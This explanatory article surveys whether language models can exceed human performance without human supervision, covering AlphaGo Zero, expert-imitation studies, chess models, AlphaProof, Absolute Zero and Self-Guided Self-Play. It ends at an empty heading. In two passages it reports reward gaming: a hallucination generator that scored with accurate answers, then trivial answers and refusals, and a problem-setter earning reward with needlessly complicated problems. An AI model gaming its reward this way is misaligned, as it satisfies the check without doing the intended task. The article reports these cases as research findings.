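# Superhuman Performance Without Human Supervision in Language Models: What It Means and How It Is Measured

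## What does the goal ask for?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Companies train these models largely on text that people wrote, sample answers that people composed for the model to copy, and people's judgments of the model's own answers. Some researchers want to replace much of this human data with experience, meaning data that a model produces by acting and observing the results. They expect models that learn this way to outperform people.

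The goal has two requirements. The model must do something better than humans, and it must be trained without human supervision. A system can meet either requirement without the other. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat one of the world's best players in 2016 after learning from records of human games. Two older Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, learned by playing against themselves but reached only a weak amateur level, according to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

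Investors are funding this goal. David Silver, who led the writing of DeepMind's Go papers, now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In an announcement from the chip maker NVIDIA, Silver said that building systems that know what humans already know is the easier problem of AI, and that the harder one is "how to build systems that discover new knowledge for themselves". Huang and Lin, of the investment firm Sequoia, which backs the company, state the aim in its strictest form. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, they promise "No pre-training. No imitation", which would rule out human text altogether. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, similarly thinks an agent should develop only from its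 actions, its observations and a reward. Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, a Chinese news report, says that Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue this, and thinks general machine intelligence may be 5, 10 or even 20 years off. A system built without human text would hardly be a language model in the present sense, since present models begin with it.

### How a language model learns

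Training starts with pretraining, in which the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the piece that came next in the text becomes more probable. After enough repetitions over a huge body of mostly human-written text, the model can continue almost any passage much as a person might. Nobody grades the model's predictions at this stage, because the text already contains the correct next piece.

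A model that only continues text is awkward to use, because a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. So developers collect demonstrations, in which people write good answers, and train the model to reproduce them. They also collect preferences by having people compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one.

Preferences usually enter through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model produces an output, a procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's preferences, typically through a second model trained to predict them. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call this "human prejudgement" because an expert judges an action without waiting to see its consequences. They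 argue that it limits what a model can discover.

The number can also come from a verifier, a procedure outside the model that checks an answer. For example, a proof checker can verify mathematical proofs, and a test program can run code and report whether it passes. With a verifier, people don't have to judge each answer, but somebody still has to decide what it checks. Kahn's definition of reinforcement learning also includes a person, since the model learns to maximise a reward "that the person training the model establishes".

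In self-play, the model learns by practising on games or problems that it sets for itself or for a copy of itself. A copy makes a convenient opponent because it is always about as strong as the learner.

### Where people can enter

People can therefore contribute to a model's results in at least seven places:

- They write the text for pretraining.
- They choose the problems on which the model practises.
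- They write demonstrations for it to copy.
- They label answers as right or wrong, or say which of two they prefer.
- They design the verifier, or whatever else computes the reward.
- They guide the model while it works, for instance by suggesting an approach or stopping a bad one.
- They run the final evaluation, choosing the test and the people to compare with.

Researchers who describe their training as unsupervised have usually removed a few of these and kept the rest. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to detect hallucinations, meaning claims that a source document contradicts or does not support. One copy of the model, the generator, writes hallucinated answers. Another copy, the detector, tries to catch them, and the two take turns improving against each other. According to the abstract, the small model matches or beats advanced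 ones "without external supervision".

Yet the detector is first trained on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the hallucinated passages. A more elaborate detector writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model generates its own reasoning for this training, but the human marks determine which pieces are kept. The generator's reward depends in part on the correct answers in an existing question set. "External" in this paper seems to mean help from a larger model, since Yang and colleagues use their own base model wherever the procedure needs a language model to check something. Doing without the larger model is a real saving, but the training signal still includes human answers.

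From here on, "without human supervision" means that no human answers or judgements serve as the training signal. Demonstrations, labels and preferences all count as supervision, as do human-written answers if the reward depends on matching them. Choosing the problems and writing a verifier do not count, because neither supplies the answers.

The rule against human supervision applies only to the training that follows pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text that humans wrote, including many human answers, but the writers were not telling a model what a good answer is, and a rule that excluded their text would exclude language models by definition. Any claim should still declare human text as an input. Human guidance while the model works on a task is not training, but it affects the performance claim because a person who steers the model contributes to the result.

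Some feedback is hard to classify. Silver and Sutton note in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and humans are part of that experience. They would count a person's report that a cake tasted good as experience, because the person has eaten the cake, but not an expert's approval of the recipe, because the expert is judging it in advance. Under the rule here, both are human judgements and therefore supervision, while a reading from a heart-rate monitor would not be.

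### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go shows what it takes to satisfy both claims. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A typical position allows about 250 options and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every line of play.

The first AlphaGo relied heavily on human games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) started with 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on an online server. They spent about three weeks training a policy network, which gives a probability to each legal move, to predict the human player's move. They then trained it for one day with reinforcement learning, in which it played earlier versions of itself for a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The resulting network beat the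 purely imitative one in more than 80% of their games. They spent another week training a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play.

During a match, the program combined these networks with a tree search, which looks ahead along promising lines of play. The search worked better when moves were proposed by the network trained to imitate humans than by the stronger network trained with reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues presume that humans pick a more varied set of promising moves. Human games shaped both the start of the program's training and the moves the finished program considered. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

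AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, did without the human games. Its single neural network starts with random parameters θ. Given a board position, it outputs move probabilities **p** and a value *v*, its estimate of the result. Before each move, a tree search guided by the network runs 1,600 simulations and returns new probabilities **π**, which usually favour stronger moves because the search has looked ahead. The game ends, the rules determine the result *z* (+1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move), and training adjusts θ to reduce the quantity

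*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the estimate *v* towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search found. The third keeps the parameters small, which guards against overfitting. None of the terms uses human moves. A better network makes the next search stronger, which yields better targets for the next round of training.

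AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues played the two against each other under the conditions of the Seoul match, with two hours of thinking time per player. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0, running on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while its opponent used 48. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 against leading professionals online, by 89–11. Master used much the same algorithm but had begun with human games.

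For comparison, the same team trained a network of identical design to predict human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did after three days of training (54.3% against 49.0%), but it was the weaker player, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. The experiment compares self-play with imitation alone, so it doesn't show how self-play compares with imitation followed by self-play. The match against Master comes closer to testing that, but Master also used hand-designed inputs and a different way of evaluating positions, so the human games were not the only difference.

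In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe an ambition to reach superhuman performance "with no human input". But the scientific paper lists the human knowledge that remained. The program had the rules, including the legal moves and the way to score a finished game. It received the board as a 19 by 19 grid, and its training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its meaning. The usual human scoring conventions are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so the team used Tromp-Taylor scoring for training. People also chose the game and borrowed the network's design from image recognition. None of this knowledge indicated which moves were good, so AlphaGo Zero meets the training claim as defined above. It also comes close to the strict form because it had no pretraining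 text.

### Better than whom, at what?

The evidence that AlphaGo Zero is superhuman at Go is indirect. The AlphaGo Zero paper reports no game between the program and a person, but the program beat other programs that had beaten people. Its rating was on the Elo scale, which converts game results into numbers that predict who will win. The team included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because ratings from AlphaGo's play against itself were unrealistically high. Given the margins of AlphaGo Zero's wins, there is strong reason to infer that it would beat any professional under match conditions, though only in Go at particular time limits.

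Time limits may affect the result. AlphaGo won all five of its formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion, but only three of the five informal games they played that week at a much faster pace. Five games are too few to show that speed made the difference. Still, AlphaGo's record against him was 5–0 or 8–2, depending on whether the informal games count, and neither record shows whether it could beat Lee Sedol.

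A claim of superhuman performance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the people, the task and the conditions. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) specifies all three. Its program played the one-on-one version of Generals.io, an online strategy game, against players on the public ladder, including the strongest humans there, and held the top place during two months of open play. It learned by self-play without human demonstrations. Because the comparison group is specified, readers can question whether that ladder attracts the best possible players, though choosing the group is a problem of its own.

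### What Go has that language tasks lack

Go is an easy case for this kind of training, although it was hard for computers for decades. Its rules are exact, so a program can play millions of games and work out the consequences of any move without interacting with the outside world. Every game ends with a winner, whom anyone can identify by counting. Playing a program against a person measures their relative strength directly. Silver and colleagues describe their method as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides see the whole board.

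Tasks such as summarising a contract or advising someone about chest pain differ from games in several ways. The model has no rules from which to compute what the client or patient will do next, and the conversation doesn't end in a position that can be scored by counting. Two summaries can't compete directly, so comparing the model's with a lawyer's requires a judge. If that judge is a person whose verdict is used in training, the model is again learning from human supervision. Silver and Sutton describe the same gap as one between closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward and open-ended problems with many rewards that seem ill-defined. They concede that the earlier game-playing systems did not move from the first kind of problem to the second.

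Some language tasks are closer to Go than others. A proof in a formal language has exact rules and a definite verdict, but no opponent. A program can be tested, but the tests can miss faults. Yang and colleagues observe that most self-play with language models has stayed in mathematics and code, where automatic checks exist. Their own experiment outside those fields shows how a model can exploit a weaker check. They meant to reward a generator for hallucinations that a detector was likely to miss, but the generator could also score highly by giving accurate answers, which the detector seldom flagged. When the team added checks that an answer really was hallucinated, the generator drifted towards trivial answers and refusals, which also passed, and the team had to penalise those separately. AlphaGo Zero could not exploit its reward in this way, because the rules that determined the reward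 also defined winning.

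## Does learning from people hold a model to human level?

Most language tasks have no rules that settle who has won, so developers rely on human text and human judgement instead. Silver and Sutton expect this reliance to keep models from surpassing people. Imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, they write, but on its own it "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". They give three reasons:

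- Useful human data is running out. Developers have already used most of the sources that could still improve a strong model, or soon will, particularly in mathematics, coding and science.
- Human data does not contain discoveries that people have yet to make. New theorems and technologies lie beyond what anyone now understands, so no existing text records them.
- Raters cannot reward what they fail to appreciate. Training on experts' advance verdicts steers the model away from any good strategy that they think is poor. Silver and Sutton say that this usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance.

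They illustrate the danger with examples from history. A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments. A model that never tests its inherited assumptions would remain "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

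A shortage of data differs from the other two problems because it would slow a model's progress at whatever level the model had reached. Silver and Sutton cite no measurements of the shortage, or of their statement that progress from human data is "demonstrably slowing". Even if they are right about both, running out of text would not have to stop a model at human level, because by then the model could know more than any of the people who wrote the text. An English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by age 12, according to Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many.

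Developers can also have models write more training text. Silver and Sutton argue that any fixed procedure for doing so will soon fall behind a model that keeps improving. Sutton has since become more critical, and he and his co-founder at Oak Lab call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

### Rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton want to replace raters' judgements with grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the environment after the model acts. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A language tutor's could be the pupil's exam results, and a program that searches for stronger materials could use simulated tensile strength. A method that every expert would have rejected can still receive a high reward if it works.

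Silver and Sutton recognise that a program that maximises one measurement would make a poor general assistant. They suggest having a separate neural network compute the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network picks out heart rate, sleep and step counts and combines them into one number. The user later says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts which measurements the network uses and how much each one counts. The model learns from a great many measurements and the human feedback is only occasional, so a little human data could, they write, support a lot of autonomous learning.

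The user's satisfaction, like the user's opinion of a cake, counts as experience for Silver and Sutton but as supervision under the definition used here. Exam results may also be supervision, since an examiner's answer key supplies the right answers. So although grounded rewards are a way past experts' blind spots, they support the claim that a model exceeds humans more than the claim that it learns without human supervision.

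Learning from consequences also has drawbacks, one of which is that they can take a long time to arrive. Silver and Sutton note that a new drug still needs real-world trials, however quickly an AI designs it. A measurement can also be a poor stand-in for the goal; for example, someone in bad health can have a low heart rate. The two expect people's complaints to correct such errors gradually, but do not guarantee it. Both problems are mild in formal mathematics, the field of Silver and Sutton's main early example, DeepMind's theorem-proving program AlphaProof.

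### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

Suppose that five people answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right, which has the probability

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If five people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 25 such people, the figure rises to about 98%. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows, as long as the voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong.

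A language model that has learned from many people's answers can take the same kind of vote. If 70% of the relevant training text answers a question correctly, a perfect imitator gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7. If the program picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it will be right 70% of the time, like the people. If it always picks the most probable answer, it will be right every time on that question. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls this choice. At τ = 1 the program uses the learned probabilities unchanged, and as τ approaches 0 it nearly always picks the most probable answer.

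Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this helps. Let *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*) be the probability that expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x*. If *k* experts contribute equally to the data, a perfect imitator learns their average:

*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*)

At temperature τ = 1, the imitator's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so in this setting it cannot exceed the best expert's score. At a low enough temperature, the imitator beats the best expert if and only if its most probable answers score better than the best expert's answers. Zhang and colleagues call beating the best expert "transcendence", a stricter standard than beating a typical contributor.

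All of this depends on people making different errors. Suppose the five people share a misconception that makes them all wrong on a fifth of the questions, and each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each person is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is now right only 79% of the time, and adding more people with the same misconception could not raise that above 80%. On a question where each person has only a 30% chance of being right, a majority of five does worse than a single person, with a 16% chance of being right.

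People often make the same errors because they share sources. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption fails for this reason in courtrooms and in many expert panels. Misleading evidence misleads every juror, so adding jurors doesn't help. Many of the people whose writing is used to train a language model have likewise read the same books.

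### Formulas that imitate experts

Psychologists measured this effect long before there were language models. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula built to imitate an expert, without using the right answers, could be more accurate than the expert. He reanalysed data in which 29 clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. The hospitals had diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. These diagnoses served as the right answers, although they were also human judgements.

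For each psychologist, Goldberg computed a weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores, choosing the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings. He then measured how well the ratings and the formula each correlated with the diagnoses, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated for 25 of the 29 psychologists, though the average correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.31. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the others, the formulas were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

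The formulas won because they were consistent. A person who is tired or bored may rate the same case differently on different days, and this random variation can only reduce accuracy. On the other hand, a weighted sum misses any real insight that is too complicated for it to express. Goldberg gives the exact condition for the formula to win:

*G R*ₑ(1 − *R*ₛ) > *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *R*ₑ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and *R*ₛ is how well a weighted sum reproduces the psychologist's ratings. *G* is the correlation between those two sums, and *C* measures the valid insight that the psychologist's sum leaves out. The left side is the gain from consistency, about 0.07 for the typical psychologist in this study, and the right side is the loss from simplification, about 0.05.

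Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists did better still, with a correlation of 0.35. A formula fitted to that average reached only 0.33, since averaging had already removed most of the randomness. But the best individual psychologist scored 0.39, so the average beat the typical psychologist but not the best one, and would not count as transcendence.

The best weighted sum fitted to the diagnoses themselves scored 0.46. Most of the gap between 0.35 and 0.46 arises because the psychologists gave the wrong weight to some questionnaire scores, and averaging cannot correct a mistake they share. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about which information matters, a formula that simulates them will reproduce those misconceptions.

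Paul Meehl, the psychologist who had collected Goldberg's data, made a related comparison in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and statistical methods had predicted the same outcomes, such as college grades or success on parole. The statistical methods did at least as well as the experts in every study, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). In a later count of 136 studies, 64 favoured the statistical method, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favoured the experts, even though the experts had more information in most of the studies.

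Some of the methods were very crude. In a 1928 parole study, a sociologist counted how many of 21 factors were in a prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail.

Many of the formulas in these studies are not evidence about imitation, because their weights came from recorded outcomes. They learned from consequences, as Silver and Sutton recommend. Goldberg derived his formulas only from the experts' opinions, so his small gain is more relevant here.

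### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in chess. They took about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023 and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training data included each game's result but no board positions, rules, player ratings or labels marking moves as good or bad. The team estimated each model's rating from 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

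At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent wins about 93% of the available game points. The model trained on players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither model surpassed the players it was trained on, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature.

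The successes happened because weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and they blunder in different ways. A particular blunder is therefore seldom the most common move in any given position. Zhang and colleagues checked this by using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature raised that chance by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions, so much of the benefit came from a few critical moves.

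They attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. Stronger players chose from a narrower range of moves in positions that occurred often enough to measure. In their terms, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors, because better players tend to make the same mistakes as each other. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Two of the models stopped near 1500 and the third did not get past it, as would also be expected if 1500 were the limit for a small model that is not shown the board.

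So a model can outperform a specific group of people after learning only from that group's moves. This model still played at an amateur level, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Answers that no single writer knew

Removing random errors is only one way a model can outperform its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied two others in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They built an artificial world of facts about fictional people and places, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about this world, and the team trained language models on those paragraphs.

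In the first experiments, the experts made random errors. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts, the model still answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the right answer could be the most common one even though most experts were wrong. A majority vote on yes-or-no questions would have failed with experts who knew so little.

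A model can also learn from specialists. Abreu and colleagues gave each expert correct knowledge of as little as 1% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. With enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, the model became almost perfectly accurate. A few specialists can therefore outweigh a misconception shared by most of the public, if the public seldom writes about the subject. It is much less clear that people on the internet write mostly about what they know.

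The hardest test required the model to combine facts. For example, naming the birthplace of a book's author requires knowing who wrote the book and where that person was born. No single expert knew both facts needed for any of the test questions. After training on 80,000 two-step questions that individual experts could answer, the model got 34% of the test questions right, compared with 20% for a method that guesses from simple associations. When the model wrote out the intermediate step first, it got more than 60% right.

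These answers were new in that none of the experts could have given them, but they followed from what the experts had written. Abreu and colleagues add that their framework does not cover discovering new skills, which is closer to what Silver and Sutton have in mind.

### Predicting the next word

Pretraining allows a more direct comparison, because people can attempt the same task. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token, a word or piece of a word, in passages from the web. Across 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was right 56% of the time, and even a model with 125 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, beat every participant. Practice made little difference, as the seven people who made more than 500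 guesses each all scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the gap comes from how models split text into tokens, since it shrank considerably when the team counted only whole-word tokens. In a second experiment, 54 people estimated how likely one token was compared with another, and again did worse than a small model. That result is weaker because the team had to infer people's probabilities and some participants found the scoring hard to understand.

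Learning this skill from human text did not limit the models to human level, because the next word in a passage records what the writer wrote rather than a rater's opinion of what would be good. That word is the right answer even if no reader could have guessed it, so training can keep rewarding a model for predicting it long after the model has become better at it than every reader.

GPT-2 predicted text better than people but wrote less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a good predictor may still be bad at planning, and that the models' advantage at prediction may come from their greater general knowledge.

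Psychologists had hoped to use language models to study how people read, since readers slow down at words they don't expect. Models that predicted text better used to match human reading times more closely, but since about 2022 the relationship has reversed, because the newest models predict words that surprise people. Oh and Linzen similarly point to models' knowledge and memory. A model is more likely than most readers to predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in", and it can retrieve a word from thousands of words earlier without its memory fading.

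### What kind of ceiling is left

A model trained on human data can exceed the level of the people who produced it, because it can cancel their random errors, draw on the right specialist for each question and combine facts that different people knew separately. The content of the data still limits the model, but too loosely to support Silver and Sutton's argument. The limit is firm for facts that depend on observation, since reading cannot reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has run. It is much weaker in mathematics, where an undiscovered theorem may follow from what people wrote down long ago, and the difficulty is finding the proof and knowing that it is right.

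The claim that raters limit a model is better supported, although "impenetrable" is too strong. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, and a reward based on many raters will be more consistent than any one of them. Neither advantage helps when most raters undervalue the same strategy. If each of five raters independently has a 30% chance of preferring the better of two answers, the majority will prefer the worse one 84% of the time, and a larger panel would prefer it even more often. A model trained on those verdicts learns the raters' mistake, and correcting it requires a signal that does not depend on their opinion.

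## How far can a model get when something outside it checks its answers?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model using a signal from a verifier, such as a proof checker. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this method became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer.

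### One round of training

Each round has four steps:

1. The training program gives the model a problem.
2. The model writes several answers, sampled with enough randomness that they differ.
3. The verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the correct answers become more probable and the incorrect ones less so.

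A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*Â*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

where *r̄* is the group's average reward, *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose that two of eight answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If only one were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so rare successes get a stronger push. Every word of a correct answer gets the same push, because the verifier doesn't say which steps were good.

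Checking a model's answers with an outside verifier often still relies on human supervision. For a maths problem in ordinary language, the verifier usually compares the model's final answer with a stored one, which typically came from a person. A proof checker or a program that runs code needs no stored answer, so systems built on either are better candidates for superhuman performance without human supervision.

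### AlphaProof

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also mastered chess and shogi. People have written few proofs in Lean, so DeepMind had a version of Gemini translate about a million problems into it from ordinary mathematical language, according to *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024). AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and training reinforced the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. Because disproofs count, a problem can still be useful for training when a translation error makes it false.

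Silver and Sutton write that the program started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more, about a thousand for every human proof.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. The programs took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest on its own variations of the problems.

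This result was neither superhuman nor free of human supervision. Dozens of teenagers scored higher, and the model trained on human proofs, which served as demonstrations. But those were a tiny share of the proofs in training, and the reward came from Lean.

### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also did without problems written by humans. Its language model writes coding tasks and tries to solve them, and a Python interpreter checks the results. An earlier paper, *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, more than doubled a model's test accuracy by fine-tuning it on puzzles and solutions that the model wrote and that passed a check in Python. Absolute Zero adds a reward for writing useful tasks.

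Every task involves a program, an input and an output. Take a program that sorts a list of numbers:

- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input 3, 1, 2, and has to predict the output 1, 2, 3.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and has to find an input that would produce it. Any input that works is correct.
- In induction, it sees examples of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program. Python tests the result on examples that the model hasn't seen.

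Running each program in Python gives the correct answer, so nobody has to write it. Python also filters the proposed tasks. A program must run without an error, avoid certain packages that could damage the system, and give the same output when run twice. The last rule excludes programs that involve chance, since they have no single correct output.

The model's reward for proposing a task is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts at the task that succeed, but the reward is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. This favours tasks that are hard but possible. The process began with a single program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say that even this was unnecessary.

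The best-known version started from a coding model with 7 billion parameters. Its average score on coding and maths tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, while the best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-curated examples, scored 48.6. Its maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. But several models trained on human maths problems still scored higher in maths, up to 45.8. The gains depended heavily on the starting model. A coding model with 14 billion parameters gained 13.2 points, while Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion gained only 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human problems.

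Absolute Zero meets the training claim as defined here, because its reward uses no human answers or judgements. People still supplied the pretraining text, the interpreter, the three task types and the rule for rewarding proposals. The results are not evidence for the performance claim. Zhao and colleagues compared their models only with other models, and the 7-billion-parameter version solved 20% of the problems on one year's AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, and 10% on the next year's.

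### When every attempt fails

If the model fails every attempt at a problem, every reward in the group is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens on exactly the problems that would extend the model's abilities. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of eight attempts will contain a success less than 1% of the time. Some developers discard problems during training if the model's attempts all fail or all succeed.

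A theorem prover's attempts at a hard theorem can all fail throughout training, so that theorem gives it no signal to learn from. AlphaGo Zero did not face this difficulty, because every game of Go has a winner, so even its first random games contained a signal.

When the solver cannot prove a theorem, a second model can propose an easier one that uses some of the same ideas. Learning to prove the easier theorem may raise the solver's chance of proving the original from practically nothing to one in a hundred, which is enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to improve it further. Researchers call this asymmetric self-play because the two models have different roles. In principle it could continue indefinitely, with the problems getting harder as the solver improves, but such systems have stopped improving in practice.

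### Self-Guided Self-Play

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, April 2026) traces much of the stalling to the problem-setter's reward. Earlier methods, including Absolute Zero, usually rewarded the problem-setter for each problem based only on how often the solver solved it. Over a long run, the problem-setter can learn to earn this reward with needlessly complicated problems that teach nothing useful.

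Self-Guided Self-Play gives a language model three roles. The Solver writes proofs in Lean. The Conjecturer sees a target theorem that the Solver hasn't proved and writes a simpler, related theorem. The Guide scores how relevant the new theorem is to the target and how cleanly it is stated. All three start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs. The Solver and the Conjecturer then learn separately, while the Guide stays fixed.

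In each round, the Solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks them. The Solver learns from its correct proofs, but only on problems that it solves at most half the time, so that easy problems don't dominate. The Conjecturer's reward for a new theorem is

*R* = *R*_solve × *R*_guide

*R*_solve is 0 if the Solver never proves the theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed. The reward is *R*_solve multiplied by the Guide's score, so a difficult theorem still earns little if the Guide gives it a low score for relevance. Suppose the Solver proves a theorem outside the easiest 30% in two of its eight attempts. Then *R*_solve is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, and if the Guide gives the theorem 0.8, the reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. A harder theorem that the Solver proves only once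 has an *R*_solve of 0.875, but if the Guide gives it 0.2, the reward is only 0.175.

In the experiments, the Guide's score ran from 0 to 8, and the team rescaled the rewards within each batch. The Guide gave up to five points for relevance, up to two for a simple conclusion, and one for having no unnecessary assumptions. A very complicated conclusion reduced the score to zero. An irrelevant theorem could still get three points if it fully met the other two criteria.

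### How the Conjecturer collapses

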